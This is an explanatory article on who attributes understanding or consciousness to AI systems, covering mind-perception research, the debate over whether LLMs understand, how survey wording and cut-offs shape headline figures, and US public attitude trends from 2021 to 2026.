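# Who Attributes Understanding to AI Systems, and What Drives Those Judgments

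## What people mean when they say an AI understands

People describe AI systems in the words they use for one another. They say that a chatbot understood the question, wants to please, or got confused. Psychologists call it attribution when a person judges that a system has a mental capacity, whether or not it does. Anthropomorphism is the broader habit of attributing human mental traits to anything nonhuman, including pets, storms and computers. Researchers now use surveys and experiments to study who makes such attributions about AI and why. Headlines then report the results, for example that most people think ChatGPT is conscious and that heavier users believe it more. Anyone establishing or checking such a claim must first determine what the respondents were judging.

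Most of these studies concern large language models (LLMs), the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. It generates text by repeating this step. Developers first train the model to predict tokens across a very large body of text. They then tune it with human feedback, using a second model's estimates of which replies people would prefer as the reward in further training. Conversational tuning matters a good deal to whether people attribute understanding to an LLM. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that the first ChatGPT was new in letting anybody talk to the model, while the model itself was no major advance on earlier ones.

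Four judgments about an AI system are easy to confuse. Understanding is a grasp of some subject matter, such as a language, a proof or a person. Agency is the capacity to reason, plan, choose and act toward goals (some studies report a closely related set of ratings as "intelligence"). Experience is the capacity to feel, for example, pleasure, fear or pain. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the system. A person can believe that a chess program plans ahead but feels nothing, or that a chatbot has mastered English grammar but has no goals. Some researchers draw finer distinctions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, listed eight capacities separately, including emotions, self-awareness, free will and intelligence. Its detailed definition of subjective experience covered perceiving as well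 as feeling, so a respondent who thought that an AI sees but never suffers could still have said that it has subjective experience.

### Understanding as a relation

The question "Does AI understand?" can't be answered until someone specifies which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recast the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. S might be LLMs as a class, one trained model, that model with web search, or the model and its human user together. T might be English syntax or a patient using a therapy app. A person who denies that LLMs understand language and a person who says that a particular chatbot understands tax law don't necessarily disagree.

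The relation between S and T is harder to define. Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations and scores 83 percent on a test. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air friction, and scores 76 percent. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, so LOOK-UP is ahead on this test. But only EQUATION can handle times that are missing from LOOK-UP's table, which is why people who judge by performance put so much weight on new cases. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, and only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. Some philosophers also require that the system acquired its ability through the right causal contact with the target, or that it has the relevant subjective experience.

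Suppose a chatbot does excellently on every test about anxiety but has never felt anxious. It understands anxiety by the ability standard, but no test score could make it meet a standard that requires having felt anxiety. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the chatbot and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen and colleagues expect such disagreements to affect whether people find it acceptable to deploy an AI therapist. Survey respondents can also differ in this way, so a tally of yes and no answers to "does it understand?" reflects both what they believe about the machine and what they take the word to mean.

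Test scores may be evidence of understanding without being what understanding consists in. Examiners treat a high mark on the bar exam as a sign of legal understanding because law students who earn one usually have relevant knowledge and experience. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored within the top 10 percent with no legal experience. Whether its score is also a sign of understanding depends on which account of understanding one accepts, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Those who think that it might cite cases such as seeing the Sun and the Earth to scale, as a bowling ball beside a peppercorn, which seems to add something that knowing the ratio does not.

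### How psychologists found the dimensions of a perceived mind

Psychologists have asked people to rate many capacities, then used statistics to find which ratings go together. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, an infant, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities, showed the characters in pairs and asked which of the two had more of that capacity. The psychologists analysed 2,399 completed surveys. They averaged each character's ratings, computed how the capacities correlated across the characters, and applied principal components analysis, a technique that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. This produced two scores, which they named experience and agency. A capacity's "loading" on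 each score shows how closely it tracks that score, with 1 as the maximum.

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Understanding how others are feeling | .54 | .83 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Respondents rated the infant high in experience and low in agency, and God high in agency and low in experience. They gave the robot moderate agency and little experience. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), the psychologists thought this mattered because people tie experience to rights, above all the right to life, and agency to responsibility and punishment. In the table, consciousness belongs about equally to both dimensions, so a high "consciousness" rating in a survey about AI need not mean that the respondent thinks the AI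 has feelings. The only one of the 18 items about understanding concerns other people's emotions, not whether the character understands a language or a proof.

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected that this design shows how people sort characters, not how they think a mind is organised. A respondent who compares characters on joy alone never has to consider whether joy goes with pain. They therefore asked each participant to rate a single entity, or in one study two side by side, from 0 to 6 on 40 capacities. Two studies used a beetle or a robot, one used both together, and the last used 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human. All four produced three clusters. "Body" included hunger, pain and fatigue; "heart" included pride, guilt, embarrassment and telling right from wrong; and "mind" included remembering, seeing and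 working toward a goal. When the researchers went back to having people compare characters in pairs, they found the two dimensions of agency and experience again, even with all 40 capacities. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the task, so neither result refutes the other.

The three-way scheme captures distinctions that the two-way scheme blurs. Weisman and colleagues found that people readily granted robots some kinds of experience, such as seeing and sensing temperature, while denying them some kinds of agency, such as free will. "Being conscious" fell under body, with hunger and pain, and "holding beliefs" fell under heart, with pride and guilt. The psychologists suspect that respondents took "holding beliefs" to mean having personal or moral convictions. Both sets of data are also older than today's chatbots. Kismet, for example, communicated by gaze, facial expression and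 babble.

Research on AI draws on both schemes. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) adopts agency and experience while noting the three-part alternatives, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) observes that researchers who disagree about the dimensions still find them the same way, by collecting many ratings and reducing them to a few dimensions. People's ratings on these dimensions need not be independent. Gray and colleagues used a statistical rotation that forces the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, but in one experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people who rated an AI as more autonomous also tended to rate it as more sentient, with a correlation of .78.

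### ELIZA, and why people attribute minds

The earliest well-known case of people attributing understanding to a chatbot involved a very simple program. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes software that looked for keywords in what a user typed and applied rules tied to those words to take the sentence apart and produce a reply. The program had no model of the user, yet people wanted to be alone with it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* recounts. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, hoped that explaining the program would dispel the impression that it understood them, and the 1966 article's stated purpose was to get readers to re-evaluate the program. *Contextual understanding by computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how the impression sustains itself. When a reply is odd, the user invents a reason for it, and that reason can make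 the partner seem deeper than before. The user concludes "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was" only when the excuses grow too massive or contradict one another.

Computer scientists now speak of the ELIZA effect when users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanism justifies. The definition already contains a verdict, so it cannot serve as a neutral name for every attribution to AI. It also leaves open why people do this. One answer is that treating a machine as minded works. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how a person might predict the next move of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the person would trace electrical states through the circuits, which is possible in principle and hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the person would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down, but the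 best chess programs of the day had become too complex even for their designers to do that. What remains is the intentional stance: assume that the machine has certain information and certain goals, work out the most rational move, and expect that one. (Experimenters have since built videos about AI on these stances.)

Dennett said explicitly that adopting the stance is a practical decision. A chess player can treat the computer as if it wanted to protect its queen, and win more games that way, without believing that it wants anything. The way people talk about chatbots is therefore weak evidence of what they believe about them. Shevlin similarly distinguishes ironic attributions, like those a reader makes to a character in a novel, from unironic ones, which the speaker would endorse on reflection. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who sought legal representation for the company's model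 LaMDA in 2022, was clearly sincere. Many users of companion apps, the chatbots sold for friendship or romance, may be pretending, or may not know whether they are.

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three causes to explain why one person attributes a mind to a thing and another does not. First, people reason from what they know best, themselves and other humans, so anything that brings this knowledge to mind and seems to fit it, such as a resemblance to humans, should encourage anthropomorphism. Second, people want to explain and predict what is around them, a motive psychologists call effectance, and the theory predicts more anthropomorphism when they are anxious to make sense of a thing's behaviour. Third, people want company, so those who lack social connection should anthropomorphise more. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which restates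 the theory for robots, lists voice and gesture among the resemblances that prompt anthropomorphism. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) traces effectance and the desire for company to ordinary social life, where people seek closeness with friends and try to predict what their enemies will do.

All three causes could apply to a chatbot, since it uses human language, behaves in ways its users cannot easily predict, and is always available to talk. But the theory concerns when people anthropomorphize, not whether their judgments are correct, so a lonely person could still be right about a machine.

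### Whether the attribution is a mistake

Deflationists hold that every attribution of a mental state to an LLM is misplaced, while inflationists hold that at least some are accurate or appropriate. These labels come from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which adds that many writers take a side on only one mental capacity. AI researchers themselves are split over whether language models understand language.

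Deflationists argue mostly from how LLMs come to produce text. Bender and Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that eavesdrops on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict the replies and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well but fails when a reply depends on circumstances it has never observed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the story to explain the worry that exposure to the form of language gives no access to what speakers mean by it. Other cognitive scientists they review conclude that LLMs "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that attributing even part of human knowledge to them is dangerous because it leads people to misjudge what the technology can do. Another argument is that a model that solves a problem but stumbles on a slight rewording probably never had the capacity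 its success suggested.

Grzankowski and colleagues find neither the argument from failures nor the argument from training decisive. A model can fail at a task even if it has the relevant capacity. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because the word may reach them as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", which is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People also make systematic errors, and readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Failures also vary between models, so a deflationist who relies on them has to test again with every release. The argument from training avoids that problem but is incomplete. Predicting the token that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a logic problem. Calling the task "next-token prediction" does not settle whether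 a model learned to reason in order to do it, just as describing a person's neurons does not show that the person has no beliefs.

Freire and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. On a model-based account, this is evidence of understanding, at least of Othello. The reviewers correctly reply that structured representations do not settle whether a system has knowledge or understanding in the human sense, so the answer still depends on which standard is used.

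The two sides disagree less about consciousness than their labels suggest. An LLM that has learned from countless human reports of joy and pain would produce such reports whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are weak evidence of feeling. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this. Their "modest inflationism" allows that LLMs have beliefs, desires and knowledge in an undemanding sense. A belief, in this sense, is an internal state that has content and plays the causal role that belief plays in behaviour. They urge caution about consciousness, which many theorists think requires far more. An obvious objection is that a thin enough definition of belief makes the conclusion trivial. They answer that the definition picks out a real, lean kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. A deflationist could accept that LLMs have this state but decline to call it belief, which would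 make the dispute largely about words.

The dispute over what "belief" means matters to researchers who study public opinion, because modest inflationists treat the public's habit of ascribing beliefs to LLMs as defeasible evidence about the word's meaning. ELIZA is one reason not to rely too heavily on that habit. Another is Weisman and colleagues' finding that "holding beliefs" went together with pride and guilt in people's ratings. If respondents take "beliefs" to mean "convictions", their answers provide little evidence about the minimal state that philosophers have in mind.

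People can attribute too much to an AI or too little. They over-attribute when they credit a program that only matches keywords with sympathy. They under-attribute when they deny a capacity simply because the system is a machine. They also under-attribute when they treat any difference between its method and a human's as proof that its solution is not general, which Millière and Rathkopf count as a form of anthropocentrism. One person can make both errors in a single conversation, believing that a chatbot feels sorry for them while doubting that it can follow an argument that it does follow. The rate of attribution in a survey therefore doesn't prove whether respondents are gullible or have good judgment.

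## How to word the question and read the answer

In 2024 several news outlets reported that most people think ChatGPT is conscious. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opened with the claim that most people believe LLMs have conscious experiences "just like humans". The full title of a University of Waterloo press release, *Is AI conscious?* (2024), included "Most people say yes". Both were based on the same survey.

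Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US adults in July 2023. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT, said how often they used such tools, and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1. The "most people" in the headlines refers to the 67 percent who chose any higher number.

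Participants also rated other mental states, such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to rate it higher on states related to feeling, which suggests that they were not answering at random. People who used ChatGPT more often gave higher consciousness ratings. According to *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024), Colombatto had expected the opposite because regular users would come to see it as a tool. The survey cannot show whether using ChatGPT makes people see a mind in it or people who already see one use it more.

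How many of the 300 leaned toward yes? The published mean, 25.56, sets a limit. Suppose that a share *p* of the sample rated ChatGPT at 50 or higher. The mean would be as low as possible if each of those people chose exactly 50 and everybody else chose 1. Therefore:

25.56 ≥ 50*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

*p* ≤ (25.56 − 1)/(50 − 1) ≈ 0.501

At most about half the sample can have rated 50 or higher, and the limit falls just below half after accounting for the 67 percent who chose at least 2. If *p* is the share who rated 50 or higher, the lowest possible mean is 48*p* + 1.67, so *p* can be no more than 0.498, or 149 people out of 300.

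The true share could be much smaller. The two-thirds who chose a number above 1 gave an average rating of about 38, which is possible even if none of them chose 50 or higher. Finding the exact share requires the individual ratings, which Colombatto and Fleming have made public. In a 2024 follow-up with the same scale, 57 percent of participants chose a number above 1, but half the sample chose 6 or below. The 2023 result supports the headline that two-thirds of those surveyed declined to say that ChatGPT clearly lacks conscious experience.

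It is also unclear what a number in the middle of the scale means, and readers have interpreted it differently. Live Science treated the ratings as confidence. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats them as probabilities. Colombatto described them to McKenzie as degrees of consciousness, from a little up to as much as a human has. The original article refers to "some possibility" in its abstract and "varying degrees" in its conclusion. A person who thinks ChatGPT has very faint experience and a person who sees a one-in-five chance that it has a full inner life could both choose 20. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites the survey as a case of "high attributions of consciousness", but a mean of 25.56 does not support that description under any interpretation.

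A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* repeated the 1 to 100 rating with 1,736 people in Poland and found that 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. This figure is more precise, but it still only counts people who chose a number above 1.

### Four ways to ask

Researchers mostly use one of four formats, and each suits a different purpose.

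| Format | What the respondent does | What the result captures | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scale | Rates one capacity, for example from 1 to 100 | How far people lean, with degree and confidence mixed together | To compare groups or experimental conditions |
| Yes, no or not sure | Picks one answer | How many people commit themselves | To estimate a share of the public |
| Probability | Gives a chance from 0 to 100 percent | Uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact | To collect forecasts or compare the public with specialists |
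| Battery | Rates many capacities one at a time | Which capacities people grant and which they withhold | To find out what sort of mind people have in view |

The ambiguity of a graded scale does less harm when researchers only compare ratings made on the same scale. If readers of one description of a chatbot average 30 and readers of another average 20, the descriptions probably made a difference, even if it is unclear what 30 means. The ambiguity does more harm when researchers use the ratings to count believers. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that a graded scale treats having a mind as a matter of degree, which philosophers dispute.

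A yes, no or not sure question produces a real count. When surveys in 2021 and 2023 gave US adults those options, between 18 and 20 percent said that some existing robot or AI was sentient, less than a third of the share in the ChatGPT headlines. (The word and the target differed too, so the format need not account for the whole gap.)

Including an "I don't know" option matters. Thellman and colleagues had 66 Swedish speakers choose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots. Three people chose the statement that robots have thoughts and intentions, 47 chose the statement that robots lack genuine ones, and 16 chose "I don't know". A yes/no question would have forced those 16, about a quarter of the sample, to pick a side, and readers could not have told which answer they had inflated. The time frame also matters. When the same people considered robots in principle, including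 future ones, the share saying yes rose from 5 to 18 percent and the share saying no fell from 71 to 52 percent. Researchers therefore need to ask "Can a machine think?" and "Do today's machines think?" separately.

A probability question avoids confusing a small amount of consciousness with a small chance of it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the US public's median probability that AI systems now have subjective experience was 5 percent, so at least half the respondents gave a chance of 5 percent or more. Someone who counted every answer above the minimum, as the ChatGPT headlines did, could still have announced that at least half of Americans see some possibility of conscious AI. The researchers more fairly reported that the public thinks it unlikely.

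The wording of a probability question can also affect the answer. Some respondents in that survey received a year and supplied a probability, while others received a probability and supplied a year. Members of the public who were given the year 2100 put the median chance of AI with subjective experience by then at 60 percent. Those who were given a 90 percent chance supplied a median year of 2075. People who had to supply a year could not answer "never", and the researchers suspect that this made their forecasts earlier. Yet when they fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts from the two versions did not differ significantly. A report of such a forecast should include the version of the question, because the wording can greatly change a single quoted figure even when it has little effect on the overall picture.

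A battery of items takes more work from researchers and respondents than a single question, but it lets a respondent credit a chatbot with memory and deny it joy without having to average the two. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, participants rated 40 capacities, each on its own page, and later had to pick out two of them from a list as an attention check. *The awareness attribution scale* (2025) covers 14 aspects of awareness with one item each and has a shortened form that is easier to add to a longer survey.

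A battery of questions also makes it easier for journalists to confuse one result with another. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* reported that 67 percent of Colombatto and Fleming's participants believed that ChatGPT could reason, feel and be aware of its existence. That figure came from the single question about conscious experience, and participants rated reasoning and emotions separately.

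### Asking about understanding

Surveys about consciousness or intelligence are poor evidence of whether people think AI understands, though they are often used that way. The same people give the same system very different ratings for consciousness and intelligence. In the 2024 follow-up reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten states the researchers grouped as intelligence and ten they grouped as experience. The intelligence items averaged 59 and the experience items 12. Consciousness averaged 22 and followed the experience ratings much more closely than the intelligence ratings.

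People who judge "understanding" by performance would probably have rated it near the intelligence items, and people who think it requires felt experience would have rated it much lower. The consciousness figure cannot show how many respondents belong to each group.

Intelligence seems the closer substitute for understanding, but a question about it doesn't specify what the system is supposed to understand. If a respondent rates ChatGPT's intelligence at 80, we can't tell whether they think it understands English grammar, a contract or the person typing. Intelligence can also include speed and a large memory, which people have long attributed to machines without thinking that the machines understood anything.

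Few studies include a direct question about understanding. The follow-up's intelligence list has "knowing", "reasoning", "communication" and "memory", but not "understanding". The Polish survey measured consciousness, and Thellman and colleagues asked about thoughts and intentions. The battery of 40 capacities includes "understanding how others are feeling", which Gray and colleagues also used, but that item concerns only emotions.

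A researcher who wants to know about understanding should therefore name the system and the target: "How well does ChatGPT, without web search, understand the rules of English grammar?" A follow-up question can then show what standard respondents used. It could ask whether they would change their rating if they learned that the system had looked up every reply in a stored list, or that it had never had any experiences. Someone whose rating drops sharply on learning about the stored list cares about what is inside the system, while someone who would keep the same rating in both cases is judging performance.

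### Comparisons and neighbouring questions

An answer can also depend on what else respondents see on the page. The preprint *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems: functionalist by default, essentialist by contrast* reports four preregistered studies with a total of 719 UK participants. Here, a functionalist judges a thing's mind by what it does, while an essentialist thinks that a machine lacks something that full mental states require, however well it behaves.

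Participants read short stories about human and artificial agents. The researchers varied how sensitively each agent responded to spatial cues, at a low, medium or high level. Participants rated the agents' awareness in the first study, their consciousness in the second, and both together in the third. In the fourth, they rated awareness along with something non-mental, which makes it possible to check whether any second question would have the same effect.

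Awareness ratings rose with sensitivity for both humans and machines, as expected if people judge by behaviour. When participants were also asked about consciousness, however, the awareness ratings for machines levelled off. At the highest level of sensitivity, participants now rated machines as less aware than humans who responded just as well. The researchers conclude that people apply different rules to "aware" and "conscious", and that asking about consciousness changes how they apply "aware" to a machine.

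A human comparison alone does not explain the ceiling, because all four studies covered humans as well as machines. The word "consciousness" seems to have changed what participants were comparing. Plausibly, those who saw both words took "awareness" to mean more than noticing things, since the researchers evidently wanted a distinction between the two. The stories also concerned spatial sensitivity, so whether the same thing happens with a chatbot and the word "understands" is an open question, which a simple experiment could test.

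A human comparison helps readers interpret a scale, because a rating of 25 out of 100 means little without knowing how the same people would rate a person or a thermostat. In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, participants rated the consciousness of a human, ChatGPT and a second AI called AICA-2 on a scale from 1 to 70. The human scored about 2.4 standard deviations above ChatGPT and 2.0 above AICA-2, while the two AIs were only about 0.4 apart. A study of the AIs alone might have correctly reported that people find one more conscious than the other, but missed the much larger gap between both and a person. Since a comparison may itself alter the ratings, the safest design shows it to a random half of the sample.

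Randomising also lets researchers check whether the order of questions affects the answers. Participants in the 2024 follow-up did two tasks in random order: rating ChatGPT's mental states and answering quiz questions with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who did the quiz first gave an average consciousness rating of 24.18, against 18.71 for those who gave their ratings first. The difference was just significant on a conventional test (*p* = .045), but a Bayesian analysis found no real evidence for it. Colombatto and colleagues checked for an order effect because the average rating had fallen since the 2023 survey, which had no quiz, and the quiz might have caused the drop. That now looks unlikely, since people who took the quiz first gave, if anything, higher ratings.

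In the rating task, participants always rated consciousness before the 20 other states, so the longer list couldn't influence their consciousness ratings. But this order may have raised those ratings, because participants who were impressed by ChatGPT and wanted to give it credit for something saw the consciousness scale first. Nobody has tested this, but a second version with the order reversed would show whether it did.

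### Literal and figurative answers

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold and that a phone "knows" where they parked. Survey respondents may also describe AI this way without meaning it literally, much as Dennett's chess player treats a computer opponent as having beliefs and goals in order to predict its moves.

Philosophers have often argued that people can attribute mental states to robots without committing to the reality of those states. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that this makes sense. On Datteri's account, attributing a state to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so merely saying that a robot "thinks" is not enough. Loose talk about what a thermostat "thinks" is therefore not attribution. This definition doesn't make surveys easier to interpret, because a researcher sees only the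 answer and still has to find out whether the respondent believes it.

The pilot study by Thellman and colleagues suggests that the gap can be wide, at least for robots. People who watch robots readily describe them in mental terms, yet 71 percent of the participants said that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions. Several explained that robots might simulate thinking through a fundamentally different process from the one humans use. To see whether these views would change, the researchers asked everyone to consider 15 claims about thinking, such as whether bacteria can think and whether thinking requires a nervous system, and then to choose again about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 kept the same view, which is some evidence that they were reporting a settled belief.

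The result needs some caution because it comes from a small convenience sample with a median age of 27. The statements were also slightly uneven, since only the one denying thoughts and intentions included the word "genuine". Someone who thought that robots have thoughts of a lesser sort could therefore have agreed with both.

Researchers can detect figurative answers by asking people to answer literally and checking whether their answers change. For example, a survey can ask whether ChatGPT "knows" the capital of France, then ask those who said yes whether they meant that it really knows or only that it gives the right answer. If most choose the second reading, the first question mostly measured how people use the word "knows". Researchers who cannot add a question can use wording that is hard to take figuratively. People are more likely to agree in a figurative sense that "ChatGPT gets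 confused" than that "there is something it is like to be ChatGPT".

### Supplied definitions and descriptions

Technical wording has the opposite problem, because respondents may not have the concept. Philosophers often assume that everyone grasps phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, before learning any theory. Sytsma and Machery argue in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that this assumption has been tested too little, and that well-known experiments by Knobe and Prinz do not establish it. Wyrwa (2022) reports in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* that, on the leading interpretation of later experiments, people without academic training do not notice the felt side of consciousness as something distinct. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* includes the claim that there is no ordinary concept of consciousness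 among those it reviews, so the matter is still in dispute.

If the sceptics are right, people asked about "consciousness" without a definition will interpret the word differently, perhaps as being awake, noticing things or having a conscience. Researchers usually deal with this by supplying a definition, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* did. Respondents then answer roughly the same question, using the researchers' meaning of the word. But the results show what people think after being given a definition, which may not predict how they will talk or vote without one.

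Giving the definition to only half the sample shows how much it changes the answers. If the halves agree, the definition probably did little harm. If they differ, researchers should always report the definition with the figure. They can also ask respondents to define the term in their own words, which identifies people who skipped the definition or read it but kept their old meaning.

Descriptions of the system deserve the same scrutiny. Participants in the 2024 follow-up first read that ChatGPT had drawn attention for detailed and articulate responses across many fields, and that it had gained over 100 million users by January 2023. These statements are accurate but flattering, and they could have shifted ratings across the whole sample, although they cannot explain why one person gave a higher rating than another, since every participant read them.

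### Who answers

Most of these samples come from online panels, whose members take surveys for small payments. The 2023 sample and the 2024 one, which Colombatto and colleagues recruited through the panel company Prolific, roughly matched the US population in age and gender. That does not make the participants typical in other ways. Panel members are comfortable online, and half of the 2024 participants used chatbots at least once a week. If frequent users attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT, as they did in 2023, a panel with too many of them will produce too high an average. Researchers can check for this by comparing the sample's reported chatbot use with that in a survey that recruits at random from the whole population, and can reweight the answers if the two differ.

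The margin of error in a news report covers only the chance variation from drawing a random sample, not the effect of choosing a different cut-off. For a share of 67 percent in a random sample of 300, the margin is about 5 percentage points either way. Moving the cut-off from "above 1" to "50 or higher" lowers that share from 67 percent to below 50 percent, a change at least three times as large as the margin.

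Careless answers are another source of error. Of the 500 people whom Colombatto and colleagues recruited in 2024, the researchers excluded 82 who failed too many simple memory questions about which answer ChatGPT had just given. A quick poll may have no such check, and on a 1 to 100 scale, random answers inflate the share of people who appear to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, because 99 of the 100 possible answers are above 1. If a tenth of a sample answered at random and everyone else chose 1, that share would be about 10 percent, though the median would still be 1.

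## What the public believes and how that has changed since 2021

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, 18 percent of US adults said that some existing robot or AI was sentient. Five years later 17 percent did, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has asked the public the same questions in five waves. The institute is a US nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it has a stake in the answers, but it registers its plans in advance and shares its data and analysis code.

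### Five waves of the same questions

In each wave, a new sample of US adults answered 86 questions: 1,232 people in November and December 2021, 1,169 in April to June 2023, 1,099 in November and December 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Survey companies recruited the samples to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for a single figure and about 4 points for the difference between two waves, because both waves' figures contain sampling error.

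In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) give the main question in full: "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist [year] are sentient?" Respondents can answer yes, no or not sure. The questionnaire defines sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", so a machine that perceives but never feels anything good or bad would not count. It defines "robots/AIs" broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains and programs with no body, so a person who says yes may be thinking of something other than a chatbot.

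Many people are unsure whether sentient AI exists. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the 2024 wave, 17 percent said it does, 45 percent said it does not and 38 percent were not sure. A journalist could truthfully write either that fewer than a fifth of Americans think sentient AI exists or that fewer than half deny it.

The question also refers to different machines each time, because it asks about those that "currently exist." Nobody who answered in 2021 had used ChatGPT. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 percent of US adults had used an LLM in the past week by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2025. The share of people who think existing AI is sentient stayed flat while the systems improved and many more people began using them. Either greater ability does little to persuade people that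 a machine feels, or something else has offset its effect.

Because each wave draws new people, AIMS can detect changes in the population but not in individuals. The share would have stayed at 17 or 18 percent whether the same people had believed in sentient AI throughout or every believer from 2021 had since given up the idea and an equal number of doubters had adopted it. Researchers would have to question the same people again to learn which happened. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, recommends starting long-running studies now and warns that attitudes may be easy to change, since many people may not have thought deeply about the subject.

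### More worry, less moral concern

Opinion has changed a good deal on how people should treat sentient AI and whether anyone should build it. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements on these topics, and the percentages below combine "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree", excluding people who chose "no opinion".

| Question or statement | 2021 | 2026 | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
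|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing robots/AIs are sentient (yes) | 18% | 17% | −1 | 0.6 |
| Sentient robots/AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% | −11 | 5 |
| Sentient robots/AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% | −11 | 5 |
| Support for welfare standards for sentient robots/AIs | 59% | 51% | −8 | 3 |
| Support for a global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs | 58% | 69% | +11 | 5 |
| Robots/AIs may harm future generations | 69% | 82% | +13 | 7 |

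The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and for the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ it is:

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. Weighting a sample to match the census makes it less informative, so the 1,232 people surveyed in 2021 provide only as much information as an unweighted sample of 942. With *n*₁ = 942 and *n*₂ = 1,344, the standard error for the sentience question is about 1.6 points. The data are therefore consistent with a small shift in belief, anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, but not with a large one. For the agreement statements, the calculation also excludes people with no opinion, assuming they were as common in 2026 as in 2021. The other five changes are almost certainly real, because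 each is larger than two standard errors and chance alone rarely produces a difference that large.

Repeating the survey question makes it easier to tell whether support for the ban is rising. Support rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023, 66 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2026. The first rise was only about 1.7 standard errors and could have been due to chance, but three consecutive rises totaling 11 points are much harder to explain by chance.

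In 2026, 85 percent of respondents agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", and only 31 percent supported legal rights for sentient AIs. Most respondents had also agreed with the statement about subservience in 2021.

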